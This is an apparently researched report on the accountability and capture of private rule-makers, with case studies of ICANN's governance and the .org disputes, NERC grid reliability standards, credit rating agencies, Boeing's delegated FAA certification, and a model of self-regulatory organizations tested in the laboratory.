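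### Why the root gives ICANN power

Computers on the internet find one another by numbers called IP addresses. People prefer names, and the domain name system translates between the two. When someone types www.noname.org, a computer at their internet provider queries a root server, which returns a list of the machines that handle .org. One of those machines returns the location of noname.org's own server, which supplies the address of the website. The root servers all publish the same short file, the root zone, which lists every ending (or "top-level domain") and the machines responsible for it.

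A company or nonprofit called a registry runs each ending. Registrars such as Namecheap buy names from registries at a wholesale price and sell them to the public. An ending that is missing from the root zone is unreachable for nearly all users, so ICANN can demand a contract with the registry before adding it. ICANN therefore controls both which endings the internet recognizes and the conditions under which registries operate them, as three arbitrators explained in the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022). ICANN's contracts have covered prices, fees, technical performance and trademark disputes.

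Anyone may set up a rival root, and several groups have. Few people use them, because a name that leads to different places for different users is not much use. ICANN enforces its rules through ordinary contracts, which registries sign because everyone else uses the same root.

This power has limits. Country endings such as .uk and .de are older than ICANN, and many of their managers have only a loose agreement with it. Twelve organizations, including NASA, the company Verisign and ICANN itself, operate the root servers, and ICANN cannot dismiss the others.

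### How the US government let go

In the 1990s the internet's naming system depended on US government research contracts. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept the master lists of names and numbers, a job called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). A company called Network Solutions ran .com, .net and .org under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. Nobody had settled who was in charge when, in January 1998, Postel asked the root server operators to take the master file of names from his machine instead of the company's. Eight of them did, until a White House adviser told him to reverse the change.

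The Commerce Department answered in June 1998 with a policy paper, usually called the White Paper, that invited the private sector to form a nonprofit corporation to take over management of internet names. The corporation was to be guided by stability, competition, "bottom-up" coordination and broad representation. The department argued that a global commercial network had outgrown management by one country's research agencies, and it expected to withdraw by September 2000. ICANN incorporated in California on September 30, 1998, and signed a memorandum of understanding with the department that November. Congress never passed a law giving ICANN its task, although it had passed one for securities associations in 1938.

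The Commerce Department's withdrawal took sixteen years longer than planned. In the meantime, the department had two means of control over ICANN. Under the memorandum and its successors, ICANN had to meet listed goals and report on its progress. The IANA contract, which ICANN performed from 2000 without a fee, covered the upkeep of the root zone. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, had to authorize each change to the root zone file.

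The NTIA could also give the IANA contract to someone else. In March 2012, with the contract up for renewal, it announced that no bid, including ICANN's, met its requirements. In June 2011, ICANN's chairman, Peter Dengate Thrush, had presided over the vote to open the root to an unlimited number of new endings, and within weeks he had joined a company that planned to apply for them. ICANN bid again and won in July 2012, on terms that included a written policy on conflicts of interest. This is the best evidence that a credible threat to withdraw a delegation affected ICANN's conduct.

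By then the department had already given up its other means of control over ICANN. In the *Affirmation of Commitments* of September 30, 2009, ICANN promised to act in the public interest, keep its headquarters in the United States and submit to regular reviews of its accountability, its security work and its effect on competition. Teams made up mostly of ICANN's own participants would carry out these reviews, and ICANN no longer had to report to the department on its progress.

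Other governments had long objected to Washington's special position, and Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 made it harder to defend. In March 2014 the NTIA offered to let the IANA contract lapse if the people who used and ran the system could agree on a replacement. It ruled out any plan that put another government or an intergovernmental body in its place. ICANN's participants delivered a plan two years later. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the handover would help authoritarian states censor the internet, and four state attorneys general sued to stop it. On September 30, 2016, a federal judge in Texas refused to block the handover, and the contract expired that night.

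Since October 1, 2016, no government has had to approve a change to the root. The United States kept one form of control, a separate agreement with Verisign that limits the wholesale price of .com names.

### The Empowered Community

The planners had to replace the threat that the US government would take the contract away. They created the Empowered Community, which ICANN (2026) describes as a mechanism through which its constituent groups can organize under California law and enforce their powers against the corporation. It has five members:

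- the regional bodies that hand out IP addresses;
- the managers of country endings;
- a council for the other endings, which includes registries, registrars, businesses and noncommercial users;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which speaks for ordinary users;
- the Governmental Advisory Committee.

The community formally appoints ICANN's directors, apart from the president. According to the NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*, a page by the regional address bodies, the community can also reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes, remove individual directors and recall the whole board. Changing the most important bylaws requires three of its members in favor and no more than one against. Recalling the board requires four in favor.

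The community has used its power of approval several times. In its latest vote, in mid-2026, four members supported changes to the oversight of the IANA work and the governments abstained, according to ICANN's published correspondence log. The community has never rejected a budget or removed a director. In 2026 the annual budgets and the five-year plan passed without a petition against them. The budget also passed without objection in 2023, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2023). Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* called this part of the community's work a rubber stamp.

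The first attempt to challenge the board came in 2025. ICANN's bylaws included the regular reviews promised in 2009, but the board had postponed the next review of accountability and transparency, which was already more than a year late. ALAC petitioned to have the decision reconsidered and needed three members in favor. *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025) reports that no other member supported the petition and that the country-code managers objected. They made a serious argument that ICANN was reviewing itself so often that volunteers could not keep up, and they wanted to redesign the system before starting another round.

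In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change that would set rules for the continued suspension of the reviews. ALAC objected in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, more than nine years after the last one, and that ICANN had halted a broader review of its whole structure in May 2025. For the petition to proceed, ALAC needed the support of just one other member within seven days. None gave it, and the petition lapsed on June 8, according to ICANN's *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*.

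An unused power can still deter, and a high threshold prevents one group from paralyzing ICANN. But ICANN offered the reviews in 2009 in exchange for less American supervision, and the body that inherited the American role let the board suspend them. Most of the community's members are groups of busy volunteers and industry representatives with business before ICANN. They can block a decision that hurts several of them, but they have much less reason to spend time on one that mostly weakens oversight.

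### Outside arbitrators and the .xxx case

A company or person harmed by a breach of ICANN's bylaws can bring a case under the Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators judge whether ICANN followed its own rules. The first case to reach a decision concerned .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites.

A company called ICM Registry applied for .xxx in 2004. ICANN's board voted in June 2005 to negotiate a contract, which implied that the application had met the criteria. Conservative groups in the United States then organized a letter-writing campaign. In August a Commerce Department official told ICANN that nearly 6,000 people had written to express concern, and asked it to delay. Several other governments also objected. The board rejected the contract in 2007, mainly on the ground that ICM did not meet the criteria after all.

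In February 2010 the arbitrators ruled for ICM by two votes to one. They held that the board had already accepted in 2005 that ICM qualified, and that reopening the question was inconsistent with ICANN's duty to apply documented policies neutrally and fairly. They also refused to give the board the deference a court might give a company's directors. They regarded their ruling as advisory, but the board approved .xxx in March 2011, nearly seven years after ICM applied, even though some governments remained strongly opposed.

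Later winners did worse. DotConnectAfrica won a ruling in 2015 over its bid for .africa, and Afilias won one in 2021 over .web, which a rival backed by Verisign had bought at auction for $135 million. Neither company got the domain, and Afilias's successor withdrew a second case in July 2026. Sophia Bekele, who led DotConnectAfrica's bid, complained in a CircleID article, *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, that ICANN offers one procedure after another without a reliable route to a remedy. Her account of the outcomes is accurate, though she has an obvious grievance and a company can win on procedure and still have the weaker claim to the domain. Since the 2016 reforms, an arbitration panel can make a binding declaration that ICANN broke its bylaws, but it can still only recommend what ICANN should do about it.

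A cheaper route is a reconsideration request, in which someone affected by a decision asks the board to review it. People file these requests often, but the board rejects most of them. In a 2016 case about domain endings such as .inc and .llc, arbitrators found that the board committee handling the requests had relied on the staff's account without properly checking it. The board is a poor judge of its own organization's work, but the requests create a record that arbitrators can examine later.

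### What governments can still do

Governments advise ICANN through their committee. If the committee adopts advice without formal objection, the board can reject it only by a 60 percent vote and must then try to find an acceptable solution. The committee also votes in the Empowered Community, except when the other members challenge a decision that followed the committee's advice.

In this role, governments can delay a decision for years and force ICANN to give reasons, but they cannot dictate the result. When Amazon applied for .amazon, Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region they share. The governments' committee advised against the application in 2013, and ICANN rejected it the next year. Amazon went to arbitration, and in 2017 a panel held that ICANN's board had to decide for itself whether a sound public-interest reason supported the committee's advice. Talks between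 Amazon and the South American governments failed, and ICANN let the company have the domain in 2019.

### The .org price caps

Until 2019, ICANN's contracts limited what registries could charge registrars for .org and .info names. The 2013 contracts set a ceiling of $8.25 and let it rise by 10 percent a year. When they expired, ICANN's staff proposed replacing them with the standard contract for newer top-level domains, which had no price cap. Almost all of the more than 4,000 public comments opposed the change. Many used an online template from the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for people who invest in domain names, so the opposition was less spontaneous than it looked. Nonprofits and government agencies also objected.

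ICANN renewed the contracts without caps on June 30, 2019. Its staff made the decision after briefing the board at workshops that produced no minutes. Namecheap, which buys names from both registries, asked the board to reconsider, lost, and went to arbitration in February 2020.

The arbitrators ruled in December 2022 that ICANN had broken its bylaws. They said the board should have made such an important decision itself, at a meeting with advance notice and published minutes. ICANN had also failed to respond to the main objections, such as the cost to an established charity of changing its web address. Apart from a catalog of the comments, its published justification was two paragraphs long. When Namecheap asked for the internal reasoning, ICANN argued that much of it was confidential because its lawyers had been involved. But the arbitrators rejected Namecheap's claim of discrimination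 and did not decide whether the public interest required price caps.

They recommended that the board study the question, perhaps with an economist. The board hired Gregory Leonard of the consulting firm Charles River Associates, who concluded that neither registry had substantial and lasting power over prices. In November 2024 the board voted to leave the caps off, with thirteen directors in favor and two abstaining, one of whom worked for a registry, according to ICANN's *Minutes* (2024). Namecheap then asked a California court to order ICANN into talks with the registries. Murphy (2025) reported in *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* that the court refused in 2025 because ICANN had considered the recommendations. Namecheap ended its remaining arbitration case in November 2025, according to cctld.ru's *Namecheap drops ICANN litigation*.

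Prices since then support ICANN's position more than its procedure does. The nonprofit that runs .org had not raised its price by August 2025. The for-profit owner of .info had raised its price every year, from $10.84 to $19, but the old cap of 10 percent a year would have allowed nearly the same price, $19.20 after six increases. Namecheap replied that the registries were holding back until the dispute was over, and the next few years will test that. The evidence so far shows a secretive decision that suited the registries, but not the clear shift away from the public interest that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

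### The sale that California stopped

Four and a half months after the price caps ended, the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, announced that it would sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The society had won the right to run .org in 2002, when ICANN's selection criteria included fees "as low as feasible". Under the sale, the registry would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising the buyer. Charities feared that an owner with no commitment to them would raise prices and censor them.

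Under its contract with the registry, ICANN had to consent to a change of control. In December 2019 ICANN said it had no authority to act on the matter, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*. It still asked the registry three rounds of questions between December and April, according to ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings*. Ethos offered to limit price increases for several years and to set up a council to protect free expression.

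On April 15, 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse and warned that he would take whatever action was necessary to protect Californians and the nonprofit community. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) identify it as a California nonprofit public-benefit corporation. The state's attorney general supervises such corporations and can sue them for neglecting their charitable purpose.

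The board refused its consent on April 30. It found that stopping the sale better served the public interest because of "unacceptable uncertainty" over the registry's future, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Stakeholder Feedback and AG Intervention Halt the Sale of Org* (2020). Ethos said the refusal set a dangerous precedent for the industry. ICANN said it had decided after extensive due diligence and had weighed all the factors, including the global public interest. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggested that ICANN might also have weighed the risk of a lawsuit from Ethos against the risk of one from Becerra.

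Nobody outside the board can say how much the letter mattered, because thousands of organizations had also protested and the board had been asking hard questions for months. But neither the Empowered Community nor an arbitration panel stopped the sale, and in March an arbitrator refused Namecheap's request for an emergency order to freeze it. The official with the most obvious means of compelling ICANN was a state attorney general using general charity law, so ICANN is less free of government than the 2016 settlement makes it look. The arrangement is also odd for a global body, since users in Kenya or India have no say in whom Californians elect as attorney general.

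### Who pays ICANN

Registries and registrars provide nearly all of ICANN's regular income, which is somewhat below $150 million a year. Most of it comes from small charges on each name registered, renewed or transferred. These charges do not depend on the name's price, so ICANN gained nothing directly from lifting the price caps on .org names, though it does gain when there are more names and more endings. Verisign, the .com registry, is by far its largest source of funds.

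Critics see the effect of this in ICANN's priorities. ALAC's 2026 petition accused it of concentrating on new endings, which bring in money, at the expense of the reviews. In 2020, ICANN also amended its .com contract with Verisign to allow price increases of 7 percent in four years out of every six, and Verisign promised ICANN $20 million over five years for work on internet security. ICANN defended the increases by saying that it is not a price regulator and that the Commerce Department had already agreed to them in 2018. That is true, but ICANN invited suspicion, whatever its reasons, by taking extra money from a company while changing its contract.

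ICANN also points out that its bylaws direct it to rely on market mechanisms where it can, and that new endings give buyers more choice. Leonard's report gives some support for this, because registrations in .org and .info fell while other endings grew. The directors with ties to registries stayed out of the 2024 vote on the caps. Such recusals are a reasonable safeguard against individual conflicts of interest, but they do little about ICANN's general interest in the growth of the domain-name business, which no director has to declare.

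### New endings and unfinished arguments

In 2026 ICANN opened its first round of applications for new domain endings since 2012. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) lists 1,615 applications from 481 applicants. On November 17 ICANN confirmed that 1,610 would go forward. At the base fee of $227,000 reported by Domain Incite, those 1,610 come to about $365 million before discounts and refunds. ICANN sets the fee to cover the cost of the program, but it also keeps the proceeds of its auctions between applicants for the same ending. After the 2012 round it put most of the auction money towards grants and moved $36 million into its own reserves.

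Of the 1,610 confirmed applications for new generic top-level domains, 864 come from North America and 504 from Europe, but only 16 from Africa and 11 from Latin America and the Caribbean, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. Applicants pay to apply, so these figures measure demand and ability to pay rather than votes, but they still fit poorly with ICANN's claim to serve the whole internet community. Objections are open until March 2027, and more than 700 applications compete with at least one other, so the review process will probably get many new cases.

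The United Nations has not changed ICANN's position, although some governments, including Russia's and China's, have long wanted states to have more control over internet names and numbers. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed a review of the internet governance arrangements that a UN summit had agreed in 2005. It reaffirmed that governments, companies, engineers and civil society should share the work. It also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, but the forum hosts discussion and cannot give ICANN orders.

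The sharpest dispute in late 2026 is among the engineers, over how to supervise the root server operators, who have never had a formal supervisor. A working group of operators and other ICANN participants has proposed an oversight council. The twelve operators would hold half of its 24 votes, and registries and country-code managers would hold the rest. In October the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the development of internet standards, objected that such a council could not hold the operators to account, according to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*. The IAB wants seats for users, governments and the technical community, and an independent body to hear appeals. It also pointed out that Verisign, which runs two root servers as well as .com, could vote twice. ICANN's board was still considering the plan that month.

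## What do electric grids, credit ratings and aircraft certification add?

For nearly forty years, North American power companies ran their shared grid under voluntary rules, much as the root server operators run their system. An industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote the grid rules from 1968. Congress then made such rules compulsory, so NERC is a rare example of a private rule-maker that has worked both with and without legal backing. Credit rating agencies show what can happen when regulators rely on private judgments that nobody supervises. Boeing's case is different because the government wrote the rules and Boeing's employees checked compliance with them.

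### The grid before and after binding rules

On August 14, 2003, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. FirstEnergy also ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The alarm software in its grid control room had stopped working, so the operators did not realize they were losing lines. The failure spread through eight states and Ontario and left up to 50 million people without electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later* (2004).

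NERC's standards already covered much of what went wrong. For example, a company that lost a major line had 30 minutes to return its system to safe limits, and it had to warn its neighbors of an emergency. FirstEnergy did neither, but NERC had no power to fine it. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), concluded that the blackout was preventable. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

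Many of the same utilities obeyed INPO without any such law, but they had stronger reasons to obey it than to obey NERC. A blackout embarrasses the company that causes it, but it doesn't threaten to close other companies' power lines. NERC also had no insurer behind it and no federal regulator that could shut down an offender.

Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005. The section lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one private organization to write and enforce reliability standards for the electric grid. That organization must be independent of the companies it regulates, though those companies must be fairly represented in choosing its directors. Electricity customers pay its fees, so no utility can cut off its funding. FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006 and approved the first 83 binding standards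 in March 2007, while telling NERC to improve 56 of them.

Industry experts draft a standard, which normally needs a two-thirds majority in a weighted vote of utilities, large customers and other groups. NERC's board then adopts it and files it with FERC. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves any part, it must send the draft back. It can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter but, unlike the SEC with FINRA's rules, it cannot write the text itself. Congress at first put a similar limit on the federal agency that supervises horse racing's private regulator.

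This limit caused a dispute in 2010. FERC had told NERC to change a standard on how companies calculate the safe capacity of their equipment, and the industry's voters had blocked part of the change. In March FERC ordered NERC to comply and to fix a voting process that could stop NERC from obeying a federal directive. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an Energy Law Journal article on the dispute, recounts that FERC also found NERC too slow to carry out other directives. Utilities had a reasonable objection, since a vote that must approve a change adds little expertise. In September FERC softened its position, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2010). It accepted that it could not dictate a standard's specific content and that NERC could choose how to solve a problem, but insisted that NERC solve it.

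NERC then let its board bypass a failed vote when FERC has ordered a standard. The board first did so in August 2024, after the industry voted down a standard for keeping solar, wind and battery plants connected during disturbances.

Where FERC did not insist, the industry could still avoid a binding rule for years. After a cold spell in February 2011 caused blackouts in Texas and neighboring states, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, but NERC published only a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, and more than 200 people died. The first binding winter standards took effect in 2023.

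NERC can impose penalties after a hearing, and FERC can review those penalties or punish a company directly. The maximum is more than $1 million a day for each violation, but many penalties are far smaller. In 2015, for example, FERC upheld a $52,000 penalty against a NextEra company that had not followed a grid coordinator's order. By contrast, Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million after a large blackout. Violation counts are a poor guide to compliance because companies report most violations themselves, so a rise may only mean that they are looking harder.

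The grid seems to have become more reliable. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) found that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe. Its 2026 edition found that the grid had again performed reliably, but with a smaller margin for error. Utility Dive reported that conventional power plants were unexpectedly out of service 9.2 percent of the time in 2025, a rate that had rarely exceeded 8 percent before. Standards can only partly address this, because Section 215 does not let NERC or FERC order anyone to build new plants.

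NERC is also assessing its own performance, and blackouts on the scale of 2003 were rare before the law changed, so two decades without one are little evidence that the law worked. Fines, federal approval and secure funding also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Still, the industry went on drafting the rules, and the main change was that companies could no longer ignore them. The 2003 blackout is good evidence that a sound voluntary rule can fail because it isn't legally binding, but the winter standards show that legal force does not make an industry write the rules it needs.

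### Credit ratings without a supervisor

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale that starts at AAA. In 1975 the SEC wrote these opinions into law by letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", a term it did not define. Other regulators copied the idea for banks, insurers and investment funds. The SEC set almost no conditions on the agencies it recognized.

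At about the same time, the agencies stopped charging investors for ratings and began charging the issuers, who sell the bonds and want high grades. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the gap to test whether ratings depend on who pays. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match.

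The arrangement failed with mortgage securities. Suppose a bank pools $100 million of home loans and sells claims on them in slices, with losses falling on the lowest slices first. Investors in the top $80 million lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. Whether that top slice deserves an AAA rating depends on how many borrowers might default together, which the agencies' models badly underestimated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that Moody's rated 30 mortgage-related securities AAA every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of them.

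A Senate investigation under Carl Levin and Tom Coburn, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), attributed part of the inflation in ratings to the law. Banks, insurers and others had to hold highly rated assets, so they too wanted generous ratings. The investigation also noted that the 2006 law that created a registration system for the agencies barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) put the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes. Raiter had run S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, so he had some reason to blame a regulator, but the Senate's findings support him.

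In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. It also created an SEC office to examine each rating agency every year and let the SEC revoke a rating agency's registration for a particular class of securities. The early examinations found that some rating agencies had apparently failed to follow their own methods or manage conflicts of interest, according to Cooley's *SEC Staff Issues Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs)*. In August 2026 a smaller rating agency, Egan-Jones (2026), announced that the SEC had declined to register it for asset-backed and government securities.

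Congress kept its ban on regulating rating methods, so the SEC can punish a rating agency for departing from its method but cannot order it to use a better one. Issuers still pay for most ratings. In Dodd-Frank, Congress asked the SEC to study a system in which a neutral body would assign each new security to an agency. The SEC reported in December 2012 (listed in *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*) but never set up the system.

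Another reform showed how much the market depended on the rating agencies. Dodd-Frank exposed the agencies to liability as experts if an issuer quoted their ratings in its offering documents. The agencies refused to allow this, and part of the market for asset-backed securities froze because SEC rules required offering documents for those securities to include ratings. Within days, SEC staff waived the requirement.

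The order to federal agencies did not bind state insurance regulators, who still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs. Insurers have increasingly bought bonds with private ratings, which only the paying investor and the regulator see. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study, found that life insurers held $478 billion of these bonds in 2025, about ten times as much as in 2017, when regulators proposed new capital charges. Insurers that faced the largest increases in required capital turned to private ratings the most. Privately rated investment-grade bonds were about three steps riskier than their ratings implied, roughly the distance from A to BBB. However, part of the extra interest they paid compensated investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

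According to Institutional Investor, a Columbia Business School study found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to run into trouble as publicly rated bonds with the same grade. KBRA, which sells private ratings, disputes the study's methods in its reply, *Private Credit*. Since January 2026, state regulators have been able to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable.

Investors pay for these private ratings, yet the ratings still appear inflated, because a better grade lowers the investor's capital requirement. Changing who pays would therefore not be enough to prevent another failure like that of 2008, which is usually blamed on payment by issuers. Regulators had given a private opinion legal weight and kept no means of correcting it when it was wrong.

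### Boeing's employees as federal inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aircraft, but it lets manufacturers do much of the compliance checking. Boeing has a unit of more than 1,000 people who inspect aircraft and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes the unit as an independent group within the company, but Boeing employs its members. The FAA delegates mainly for practical reasons. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

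Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people, according to AP News' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. On both flights a single faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

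During development, Boeing had increased how far one activation of MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

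The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

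The 737 MAX crashes had other causes besides delegation. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS, and those staff were doing work that the FAA had not delegated. Indonesian investigators also blamed the first crash on a badly calibrated replacement sensor, maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. After that crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

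The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit and assign them FAA advisers. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a new or unusual critical design feature. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and supervisors who interfere with unit members face civil penalties.

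In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs. A month earlier, the cover over an unused door opening had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* noted that the blowout increased scrutiny of Boeing's unit, although it was a manufacturing failure.

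The FAA has shown that it can take back part of a delegation. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificate that each finished MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In 2022 it also renewed Boeing's delegated authority for only three years, though Boeing had asked for five, according to a Reuters story in Air Freight News. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the two models in alternate weeks. After eight months in which Boeing's findings were comparable to the FAA's, the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026.

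The alternating weeks were a sensible test, which the FAA could run because it still had inspectors who could do the delegated work. Few supervising agencies could do the same. But the certificate only confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. MCAS was part of the approved design, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether Boeing's engineers would now report a dangerous design. Boeing did not write the rules that its employees applied, so industry influence over rule-writing cannot explain why they stayed silent. The more likely reason is that their pay and careers depended on the company they were checking.

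## Which features kept private rule-makers accountable, and which led to capture?

Boeing's inspectors depended on the company they were checking, and an industry body that polices its own members has a milder version of the same problem. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this problem mathematically and concludes that such a body will investigate its members less often than customers would like, but that the threat of government investigations can push it to do more.

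### A model of an industry policing itself

In the model, a customer hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment that turns out either well or badly. Only the agent sees the result, so an agent whose investment did well can report a failure and keep the difference. The customer can discourage this by paying a fee for a reported success. A regulator also discourages it by investigating some share of the reported failures (the investigation probability) and taking everything from any agent who lied. The more often the regulator investigates, the smaller the fee needed to keep agents honest.

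The industry's self-regulatory organization (SRO) chooses how often to investigate with the aim of maximizing agents' welfare. The government can also investigate, and it aims to maximize customers' welfare, but each of its investigations costs more because it knows less about the business. Customers pay for all investigations, and they will not invest if an agent offers them less than they could get elsewhere.

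Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a game for a laboratory experiment. Their numbers are invented, so they only illustrate the logic. An investment pays 200 with a probability of 25 percent and 20 otherwise, so an agent who hides a success keeps 180. If the investigation probability is p, the smallest fee that keeps an agent honest solves

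√fee = (1 − p) × √180

The left side is what the fee is worth to an honest agent, and the right side is what lying is worth, since a liar keeps the 180 only if nobody investigates. The square roots reflect the assumption that agents dislike risk. With no investigations, the fee must be the full 180. If the SRO investigates 32 percent of reported failures, the required fee falls to 0.68² × 180, or about 83.

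An investigation by the SRO costs 10, and customers' outside options are spread evenly from 5 to 105. At an investigation rate of 32 percent, a customer can expect about 42, which is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × (200 − 83), less 0.75 × 0.32 × 10 for investigations. The 37 percent of customers whose outside options are below 42 will invest. The table repeats the calculation for two other rates, and its last two columns give the payoffs from the experiment. The industry's payoff measures agents' satisfaction, and the customers' payoff is their average gain over their outside options.

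| Reported failures the SRO checks | Agent's fee for a success | Customer's expected return | Customers who invest | Industry's payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 20 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 42 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 55 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) with no government behind it chooses 32 percent, which gives agents the highest payoff. It does not choose zero because very high fees would drive most customers away. At 67 percent, customers would be almost twice as well off, but agents would lose about a third of their payoff.

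Now suppose the government sees what the SRO has chosen and can add its own investigations, at a cost of 40 each. If the SRO stays at 32 percent, the government's best response in the experiment is to check another 32 percent. The fee drops to about 23 and the industry's payoff falls from 17 to 10. If the SRO checks 67 percent, the government has no reason to add any investigations, and the industry gets 11. The SRO therefore does slightly better by being strict, because its own investigations are cheaper and leave more customers willing to invest.

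In this outcome the government never investigates anyone, so the theory is hard to check from outside. A regulator may bring very few cases either because its presence deters misconduct or because it has stopped paying attention.

Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play the roles of government and SRO over ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the choices that the theory predicts, compared with about 11 percent if they had chosen at random. Those playing the government nearly always picked their best reply, while those playing the SRO often failed to anticipate it. Van Koten and Ortmann reasonably regard this as support for the model, but at least four pairs in ten still missed the predicted outcome. Choices made from a table of payoffs are also weak evidence of how an organization with lawyers and lobbyists would behave.

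The good outcome depends on the government seeing how strict the SRO really is. In *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, Van Koten (2018) considered an SRO that can announce one policy and carry out another, and found that such an SRO leaves all the investigating to the government. With the payoffs above, the industry would get 8 instead of 11, and customers 6 instead of 13. Van Koten suggests a fairly light remedy, which is for the government to verify that the SRO does what it announced and punish it if it does not. The Nasdaq scandal fits this version of the model well, because the SEC had ample power over the NASD but did not notice its lax enforcement in time.

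The model also assumes a government that wants only what is best for customers, which describes Congress poorly in the disputes over stock options and bank losses. The model leaves out reputation too. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that an SRO's investigations can crowd out the penalties that customers would otherwise impose on agents with a bad record, leaving agents better off and customers worse off.

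Finally, even an unsupervised SRO in the model investigates a little because customers can leave, which is harder for people who live near a chemical plant.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

Self-regulation in the American chemical industry has been measured unusually well. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. The program's codes contain more than 100 management practices, but they mostly prescribe procedures. The pollution code, for example, asks for ongoing reductions without naming an amount. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no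 iron fist". For the first decade companies graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

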